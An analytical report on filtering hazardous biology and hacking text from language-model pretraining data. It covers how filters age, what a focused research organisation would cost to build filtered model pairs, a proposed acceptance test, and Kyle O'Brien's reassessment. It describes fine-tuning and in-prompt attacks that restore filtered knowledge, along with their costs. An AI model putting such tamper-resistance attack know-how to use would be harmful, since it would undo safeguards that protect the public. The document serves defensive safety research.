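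To measure how much ability such an attack restores, a tester also needs the unrestricted version's score. Moonshot published that score for an internal test that outsiders cannot run on an attacked model, but the published table has no such score for ExploitBench, which they can run. If Moonshot published the ExploitBench score, researchers could measure how durable its filtering is without access to the unrestricted weights.

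A private test has the advantage that other developers cannot train on its questions. A government institute could keep that advantage by running its own private test on both versions and publishing only the scores. That would confirm the size of the effect, but would not show how much hacking text the filter had missed.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Public code | Private | Private |
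| Comparison model | Matched and public | o4-mini, a different model | Similar version, tested internally |
| Main test of the effect | Public | Partly public | Private |
| Fine-tuning attack by the developer | Yes | Yes | None reported |

### How a filter ages

The *Deep Ignorance* filter was trained on particular papers and web pages to recognize hazardous text. A developer who uses it in 2027 will have different training data, and the filter may miss more of the hazardous text. Roland and colleagues' experiments suggest this could make filtering less effective, since their filtered model still learned a good deal about the removed subjects when half of the text had no labels.

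The table gives a judgement on each likely change. Most of these judgements are based on how the filter works, because the experiments so far provide only indirect evidence.

| Change in the data | Keyword list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Newer English web pages | Should still work | Should still work, but needs checking |
| Specialised annealing text | Should still work for similar sources | May need a new threshold or new examples |
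| Text written by AI models | May miss paraphrases | Needs examples from the new source |
| Reinforcement learning | Covers written tasks at best | Covers written tasks at best |
| Other languages | Misses most of the material | Needs retraining |
| New research | Misses new terms | Needs retraining from time to time |

### Newer web pages and annealing data

DCLM, the main corpus for *Deep Ignorance*, dates from 2024. Newer English collections contain similar kinds of pages, so the filter should remain useful on them. The keyword search is easy to split between machines, so repeating it takes little time.

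It is hard to tell whether a filter still works after the training data changes. The share of pages that the filter flags is a poor guide, because it can flag as many pages as before and miss more of the hazardous ones. A developer should instead label a random sample of the pages that the filter did not flag. If a sample of n pages contains no hazardous ones, the share of hazardous pages among all unflagged pages is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

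For a corpus like DCLM, a sample of 30,000 unflagged pages would be enough to check what the blocklist missed. If none were hazardous, that would put the rate below one in 10,000, or at most 37,500 of the 375 million unflagged pages. Based on Llama's labels, the blocklist flagged roughly 3.9 million pages with proxy knowledge, so it would have caught about 99% of such pages. O'Brien and colleagues labelled about 75,000 flagged pages, so this check would take less than half as much labelling. An expert would need to review any page the model labelled hazardous, because a few mistakes would change the result.

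Annealing data needs more care than pretraining data, because developers deliberately add specialised text at this stage. In *Deep Ignorance*, about 11% of the pretraining documents flagged by the blocklist scored above 0.5 on the classifier (0.94/8.42), compared with about 22% of the flagged annealing documents (2.02/9.36). Flagged text in the annealing data was therefore about twice as likely to look clearly hazardous, and it also had more influence on the model. A threshold chosen on web pages may be wrong for annealing data.

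A developer can use different stages of the pipeline for different sources. For example, scientific papers could go through the keyword search, the classifier and then a larger language model, while ordinary web pages go through only the first two. A new format, such as laboratory records or computer code, would need its own labelled examples. Moonshot found hacking material in its mid-training text, which suggests that developers should check specialised data even when they did not mean to include anything dangerous.

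### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other language models. If those other models have hazardous knowledge, their output can reintroduce what the filter removed from the web data. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier was trained partly on papers that Llama had rewritten, so it may work well on text in a similar style.

Other synthetic text could be harder to catch. A model might explain a technique in simple words for a beginner, using fewer than two terms from the blocklist, so the document would never reach the classifier. Chen and colleagues also found that their most accurate filter on synthetic documents was not the best one for training a model on real data. A filter built for real documents could likewise fail on synthetic ones, so a developer should label some of the synthetic text before relying on the filter's earlier score.

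Training on the outputs of another company's model makes the problem worse, because the developer may not know what that model learned. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's technology, which means training a model to imitate another model's outputs. The accusation is not proof, but any developer who trains this way has to filter those outputs as carefully as web pages.

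Generating synthetic text with a filtered model would be safer, because the model cannot easily write facts it never learned. This could be a practical use for filtered models, but the *Deep Ignorance* models are too weak to produce good training text for a modern system, so someone would first have to train a much stronger filtered model.

### Reinforcement learning

A document filter covers only a small part of reinforcement learning. It can scan the written instructions for a task, but much of what the model learns comes from its own attempts at the task. A task that involves fixing software bugs, for example, may contain no suspicious words and still teach skills that are useful in a cyberattack.

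Moonshot dealt with this by removing whole tasks. Tasks are probably the right unit to filter, and a person can review a list of them more easily than a corpus of 400 million documents. However, the remaining general coding tasks may still have improved K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

Searching the live web during training can also weaken a filter, because the model can read pages that its developer removed from the pretraining corpus. Wallace and colleagues deliberately trained gpt-oss this way. To keep the filter effective, a developer would have to filter the search results too, or let the model search only a fixed collection of approved pages.

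Reinforcement learning may undermine data filtering less in biology than in hacking. A model can practise writing exploits on a computer and get immediate feedback on whether they work, but learning how a virus behaves requires laboratory results. Reinforcement learning could still make a model better at reasoning from the general biology in its training data.

### Other languages

DCLM, the papers that supplied the keywords, and the classifier's training data are all in English. Many scientific terms look similar in French or Spanish, so the keyword search might catch some pages in those languages, but it would catch far fewer in Chinese or Arabic.

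A developer could translate the keywords and the labelled papers, then train a multilingual classifier. A direct translation may miss abbreviations or informal names that a scientist might use when writing in Chinese, so native speakers would need to check samples of the pages that the filter kept.

The finished model also needs testing in every language it was trained on. Western models gave censored answers in Simplified Chinese, which suggests that what a model learns from text in one language may show up most strongly in that language. A model could fail virology questions in English and still answer them in Chinese.

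### Newly published research

A keyword list cannot include the name of a virus or technique that did not exist when the list was compiled. The *Deep Ignorance* list is broad enough that it would probably still flag a paper on a newly discovered virus. Two matching terms are enough, and such a paper would probably contain the name of the virus's family and common terms such as "vertebrate cells". The classifier would then have to identify the paper as hazardous from its general resemblance to older ones.

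A team could measure how fast this protection fades without training a language model. It could sort the 24,453 papers in the forget set by date, build a keyword list and classifier from the older ones, and test how many of the newer ones the filter catches. An occasional update would be enough if recall fell from 98% to 95% over five years, but if it fell to 70%, developers would need a maintained service rather than a single release.

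The tests also go out of date. WMDP-Bio dates from March 2024, so a model trained in 2027 could score at chance on it and still answer questions about dangerous findings from 2026 correctly. A developer who updates the filter also has to commission new test questions, or the score will gradually stop measuring current knowledge.

Filters for protein models should last longer, because a rule that removes every sequence labelled as viral also covers viruses discovered later. Cybersecurity filters should go out of date fastest, because researchers constantly publish reports of new vulnerabilities. A model can learn from each report how a certain kind of mistake leads to an attack, but the same text helps defenders repair their software.

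### Which parts of a release last

The method for building a filter goes out of date slowly, because another team can follow the same steps with new papers, a newer labelling model and a different classifier. The code should also remain useful if it does not depend on one corpus and someone keeps it working with current software. The labelled papers are worth keeping as a starting point, even after they no longer cover the whole hazard.

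The keyword list and trained classifier need regular updates. A filtered corpus becomes outdated faster than either, because it contains no new pages and developers prefer to choose their own data mixtures. In the long run, it is useful mainly for reproducing old experiments exactly.

Researchers don't need matched pairs of models to be good products, so a pair from 2025 will remain useful for research on unlearning and for checking evaluations.

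The models' size and skill limit that usefulness. The 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models were already weaker than popular models of their size when EleutherAI released them, and they cannot carry out long tasks. They are poorly suited to studying whether a model can work out missing facts by reasoning, or whether reinforcement learning restores a filtered ability. The ESM-2 experiment suggests that some effects of filtering may also appear only in much larger pairs of filtered and unfiltered models.

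## Whether a fixed-term engineering team could deliver and test a filtered model

Building and properly testing a larger pair of models would take several engineers and more computing power than most university groups can afford. A focused research organisation (FRO) could do this work. An FRO is a non-profit team funded for a fixed term to build one public good, such as a tool or a dataset, for other researchers.

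### What focused research organisations are for

*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* describes what Marblestone and Gamick learned from starting almost a dozen such organizations through Convergent Research, a non-profit they founded in 2021. They looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. One of their teams is building an imaging system meant to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper.

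Proponents of focused research organizations (FROs) think most scientific work does not need one, and they look for gaps that existing institutions are unlikely to fill. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Focused Research Organizations*, academic incentives work against large teams and against projects that may produce nothing publishable, while companies have little reason to build something they will give away.

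Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-Scale Science* quotes Convergent's definition of a focused research organization (FRO) as one that pursues measurable technical milestones set in advance and leaves open-ended basic research to others. But Marblestone and Gamick found that rigid milestones worked badly, because nobody could forecast the right ones years ahead. They now advise teams to keep a fixed long-term aim, revise near-term goals several times a year, and agree on points at which they would abandon the project. They also expect a team to find active users and to plan from the start who will maintain the product when the funding ends.

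A filtering project would have a clear product (a matched pair of models, the filter and the tests) and milestones that are easy to write. But universities and existing non-profits may be able to do the work themselves, since *Deep Ignorance* came from a non-profit, a government institute and a university, and a leading conference published it. They have less incentive to do the duller jobs that would make the evidence more reliable, such as training the same model three times or updating a keyword list every year. An FRO would be better suited to those jobs than to another first demonstration.

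### The people and computing behind *Deep Ignorance*

The paper has ten authors, but the work amounted to fewer than ten full-time staff. Two people led most of it. Kyle O'Brien ran the filtering and pretraining, and Stephen Casper ran the attacks and the comparisons with other safeguards. Five others helped with technical work, logistics and writing, and three senior researchers advised.

CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the processors that O'Brien and colleagues used to develop the filters, and the fine-tuning attacks ran on Isambard, a British supercomputer. The project had a $476,000 contract for pretraining, which the donation did not cover.

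In those pretraining runs, each H100 performed an average of 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 56% of the peak that Nvidia quotes. One run therefore took

(3.14 × 10²²) / (5.58 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 15,600 processor-hours,

or about five days on a cluster of 128 H100s.

An H100-hour rents for about $2 to $12, with a market median of $3.39, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), published on the website of Akash, which rents out H100s. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists $5.97 for prepaid blocks of capacity from Amazon. Amazon's price may be more realistic than the median for a pretraining team, which needs many connected processors at once.

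| Models | H100-hours | Cost at $3.39 | Cost at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 6.9-billion-parameter model | 15,632 | $53,000 | $93,000 |
| One filtered and one unfiltered model | 31,264 | $106,000 | $187,000 |
| Three of each | 93,792 | $318,000 | $560,000 |
| The *Deep Ignorance* set | about 68,200 | $231,000 | $407,000 |
| A pair four times as large, trained on four times as much text | about 500,000 | $1.7 million | $3.0 million |

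The estimate for the *Deep Ignorance* set assumes four pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens and eight annealing runs of 50 billion, as the list of released models suggests, for a total of 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 4.4 times as many as for a single model. The $476,000 contract would have bought roughly twice the computing that the finished models needed at $3.39 an hour, or 17% more than they needed at $5.97. A new team should leave a similar margin for trial runs and hardware failures.

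The last row of the table assumes that the larger models would use the processors just as efficiently. Training that pair would take 128 H100s more than five months, so the team would need a bigger cluster.

Salaries would probably cost at least as much as computing. Six people working for two years at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $3 million. Adding three small models of each kind and the larger pair would bring the total to between $5 million and $6.5 million. If trial runs and failures doubled the computing bill, the total would be $7 million to $10 million, still at most half the minimum that Marblestone and Gamick had in mind. A filtering project of this kind would therefore suit a smaller fixed-term grant, unless it took on several hazards or much larger models.

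### Buying computing on a deadline

A fixed budget is risky because the price of GPU rental, its largest expense, keeps changing. SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* in early 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by 40%. A rise of that size would add about $127,000 to the cost of the six small models, calculated at the lower price.

A small group can get around part of this problem, as Geodesic Research has. Geodesic, an AI safety non-profit in Cambridge, England, where Kyle O'Brien now works, has access to Isambard, which has about 5,000 processors of a newer type, and lists advisers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a funding application, it valued the H100 time it had received from the UK AI Security Institute at about $500,000, more than the $334,660 its founders had received in cash grants over the same year. But O'Brien writes that Geodesic ran into unexpected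 bottlenecks during six months of buying computing with philanthropic money. A similar delay could take up a quarter of a two-year term, so a team with that term should secure its computing before it hires everyone.

Geodesic is moving away from full pretraining runs. It found that midtraining was enough for its own research on adding documents to improve how a model behaves, and that starting from existing models let it work with larger ones. Leading AI companies also told it that they could adopt changes to midtraining more easily than changes to pretraining, which require training a model from scratch.

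A filtering project cannot take the same shortcut, because any existing base model trained on unfiltered text already has the hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was much less effective when it began partway through training. The companies' advice is still a warning about adoption. A filter for pretraining data can affect a company's products only when the company next trains a model from scratch.

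### An acceptance test

Funders and engineers should agree before training begins on what counts as success. The test proposed here measures how little the model knows about the target subject, how well it performs on everything else, how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge, and whether outsiders can reproduce the results. The thresholds are a starting point for negotiation, since no standard exists.

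To count as making a model ignorant, a filter should remove at least 80% of the unfiltered model's score above guessing on both repaired versions of WMDP-Bio. Both of the main *Deep Ignorance* filters pass on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test, the strictest filter passes only if the *Deep Ignorance* models can guess about as well as Llama 3.3. Any future test should measure how well they guess by giving them the answer choices without the questions, which would take very little computing.

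For other abilities, the developer should show with 95% confidence that filtering lowers scores by less than one percentage point on general exam questions and less than two on harmless biology. Finding no significant loss isn't enough, because a small or noisy test will rarely detect one. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the difference between two models' scores has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The model trained with the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter lost 1.7 points, which is over the limit. The model whose annealing data went through the classifier lost only 0.1, but the true loss could be 1.3, so it neither passes nor clearly fails. Training each kind of model three times would give a more reliable estimate and show how much scores vary by chance. Someone would also have to rerun the harmless biology questions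 on the public models to get exact scores.

To measure recovery, the tester should record how much fine-tuning the most effective attack needs to bring the filtered model up to the unfiltered model's original score. One reasonable threshold is ten times the fine-tuning needed to undo the best post-training safeguard. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* meets this threshold, at least when fine-tuning is measured in steps.

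An absolute threshold is much harder to set. The main attack cost about $50 and may not have restored all the filtered knowledge. If a funder wanted recovery to cost at least $10,000 in computing, the model would have to withstand 200 times as much training, or 61 billion tokens. That is more text than the whole annealing stage used, and would require 400 passes over the forget papers. Few hazards have enough text for such an attack to make sense, so a threshold in computing costs would be a poor measure of how well the model is protected.

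A better test would vary the attacker's data: all the forget papers, a tenth of them, a hundredth of them, and papers that a non-specialist collected in one day. If the non-specialist's papers restored nearly as much of the filtered knowledge as the full set, filtering would offer little protection against anyone able to fine-tune a model. The right threshold depends on whom the developer hopes to stop, and nobody has agreed on that either.

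To reproduce the work, a team independent of the developer should rebuild the filter from the published materials, repeat the tests on the released weights and train at least one small pair of models from scratch. EleutherAI's release makes most of this possible, although the team would have to train its own classifier. Retraining a full-sized pair would cost $106,000 to $187,000, which the project should budget for. Anthropic's experiment is not a reproduction, because it used a different filter and different models.

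| Part of the test | Proposed threshold | Result for *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 80% of the score above guessing removed on both tests | Passes on cloze; multiple choice depends on the guessing rate |
| Other abilities | Loss below one point generally and two in harmless biology | Strictest filter fails; the other main filter is too close to call |
| Recovery | Ten times the fine-tuning that undoes a post-training safeguard | Passes, but there is no agreed absolute threshold |
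| Reproduction | Outsiders repeat the tests and retrain a pair | Mostly possible with the published materials |

### Why a pass would not show lower risk

A model could pass every part of this test without making an attack less likely. A low score on WMDP-Bio shows only that the filter removed the proxy knowledge. The same method might work on dangerous material, but somebody would have to test that privately.

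Any effect on real attacks would also depend on whether the developers of strong open-weight models adopted the method, since an attacker could otherwise download an unfiltered model.

Passing the test could be more useful to a company that keeps its weights private. Such companies increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model still doesn't show hazardous knowledge after testers alter its weights, it probably lacks the dangerous capability altogether, which would support a safety case.

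### Use of the released models

O'Brien and colleagues hoped that others would use the models to study unlearning, the networks' internals, and how knowledge forms during training. They invited researchers to attack the models to find out whether filtering is easier to undo than their own tests suggested. They also ask how a network that never learned a subject differs from one in which later training only suppressed it.

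Citations are a poor guide to how much researchers have used the *Deep Ignorance* models. The 2026 study of protein models, for example, cites the paper but used none of its language models. A researcher who tests an unlearning method on the weights may mention them only when describing the experiment.

Later use of the method is easier to trace than later use of the weights. *Alignment Pretraining* used a similar blocklist to remove discussion of AI systems. In a later project, Kyle O'Brien and three colleagues from Geodesic and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, pretrained models with and without text on how an AI system might subvert its developers' safeguards. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subversion but preserved their general knowledge of machine learning. O'Brien works at the group behind both projects, so they are weak evidence that outsiders have adopted his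 approach.

A new project could avoid some of this uncertainty by recruiting users before it trains any models. For example, two unlearning groups and a government evaluator could specify what they need and agree to publish what they do with the models. If nobody is willing to commit, the funder finds that out after spending almost no money.

### Kyle O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien wrote that his paper may have presented filtering too favourably. He still found it impressive that filtering prevents a model from learning a subject, but he considered it insufficient on its own because an attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model on relevant data or put the information in the prompt. He thought the paper should have been written from the attacker's perspective and centred on that conclusion.

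The paper reported that no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt, and its abstract mentions the weakness to information in the prompt. But its title and main claims are about resistance to tampering, and readers are likely to remember those. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, for instance, presents filtering as a promising direction that may be substantially more effective than current post-training methods. That comparison is fair, but a method much better than refusal training can still fail against a determined attacker.

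Kyle O'Brien also withdrew an argument from his summer 2025 paper, which suggested that a model with a search tool adds little danger because anyone who can search could read the results without the model. He now thinks he relied too much on how chatbots worked at the time. He knows how to program, but Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously. Similarly, an attacker who already has the right papers might still gain a great deal from a model that can act on them.

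This is a good objection to the original argument, but one programmer's experience does not settle how much agents would help with biology. A coding agent can run a program and immediately see whether it works, whereas much biology work needs a laboratory. An agent could still read hundreds of papers, compare methods and explain failures, none of which the *Deep Ignorance* tests covered.

A robust solution, in his view, would stop an open-weight model from learning the hazardous subject through fine-tuning and from reasoning about it when a user supplies the information. He thinks the obstacle is a lack of scientific understanding, and that scaling up known techniques won't remove it. Aggressive filtering may help for a while, but he does not expect it to keep working as models improve.

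He criticised open-weight developers for only now beginning to invest in filtering, the simplest approach, and for neglecting research on anything stronger. He argued that if they fear dangerous capabilities will threaten the future of open models, they should invest heavily in tamper resistance at once. He wants them to succeed because outside safety researchers can study open models and could use them for AI labour if access to closed models becomes scarce. He also plans to write about his paper as a case study in how well-meant safety research can do harm.

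O'Brien's emphasis was different in earlier comments, where he wrote that pretraining research offered many easy gains and deserved much more effort. He especially wanted to see how filtering changes with scale, and he hoped to remove knowledge of hacking without harming ordinary programming ability. These aims are compatible with the reassessment if the goal is to make a closed model easier to control, since its users cannot retrain it at will.

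### The replies

One reader doubted the problem was serious, because companies that advertise filtering tend to release poor open models under the name of a better product. Kyle O'Brien gave Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample. He thought one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of using safety claims as marketing, since its private test showed only a small effect while the headlines said the company had curbed the model's hacking ability. But he did not think anyone could call such a capable model unimportant.

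The reader replied that the model Moonshot had demonstrated might be important, but that the weights it released probably would not be. Moonshot has since published weights under the same name, and K3.1 Pro ranked first in a public ranking of open models, according to news coverage of the release. That is evidence against the prediction, but ruling it out would require independent tests of the downloaded weights.

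Another reader, who had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers, asked which companies treat it as a robust solution. The public record partly supports this doubt. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss but also tested what a skilled attacker could do with the model. Moonshot is closer to what Kyle O'Brien described, because it publicised its filtering without reporting a fine-tuning attack to test it. This one example justifies a warning but does not show that the practice is common.

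By contrast, a third respondent had been pessimistic about filtering but had become more hopeful. The discussion also cited Sarah Edwards, a British MP, who asked at a parliamentary hearing with the AI Security Institute in October 2026 why a model meant for specific public-sector tasks has to train on everything in the world. A developer could filter a narrow model's training data much more aggressively, because losing unrelated science would hardly matter. Makers of general-purpose open models have less freedom to do this because their users expect broad knowledge.

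### Whether to fund such a project

The best argument for a fixed-term project is that many researchers could share one expensive set of models. A pair costs at least $106,000 to train at the prices above, and few academic groups would spend that on a control for an unlearning experiment. Training pairs of larger models, with repeated runs, would also show whether the *Deep Ignorance* results hold for more capable models, which can reason about what they were not taught.

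Kyle O'Brien's reassessment is a strong argument against presenting such a project as a safeguard. A team could meet every milestone by scaling up a method that someone with suitable papers can undo, and companies could then cite the result as evidence that their open models are safe. The money might do more good funding researchers who are looking for a method that also works when the attacker has data.

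The search for a stronger method does not fit the focused research organization (FRO) format well, because nobody can reliably schedule a scientific discovery. But Marblestone and Gamick intend FROs mainly to build tools for other people's research, and the researchers looking for a stronger method will need models to test it on. With a filtered model, they can study how to stop a model from gaining hazardous knowledge through fine-tuning or reasoning from the prompt, without also having to erase what it already knows. So the project makes more sense as a test bed for that research than as direct protection for the public.

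Marblestone and Gamick also want projects to be able to start with just enough money to find out whether the full version is practical. A trial of this project could use the models EleutherAI has already released. Attacking three of them with two methods and four amounts of text, and repeating each combination three times, would take 72 runs. If each run took no more than 10 processor-hours at $5 an hour, the computing would cost at most about $3,600. The team could also measure the models' guessing rates and rerun the biology questions in a few days. If a small or badly chosen set of papers restored most of the missing knowledge, the funder would have little reason to pay for a larger filtered model as a safeguard, and the decision would depend on whether enough researchers had promised to use it.
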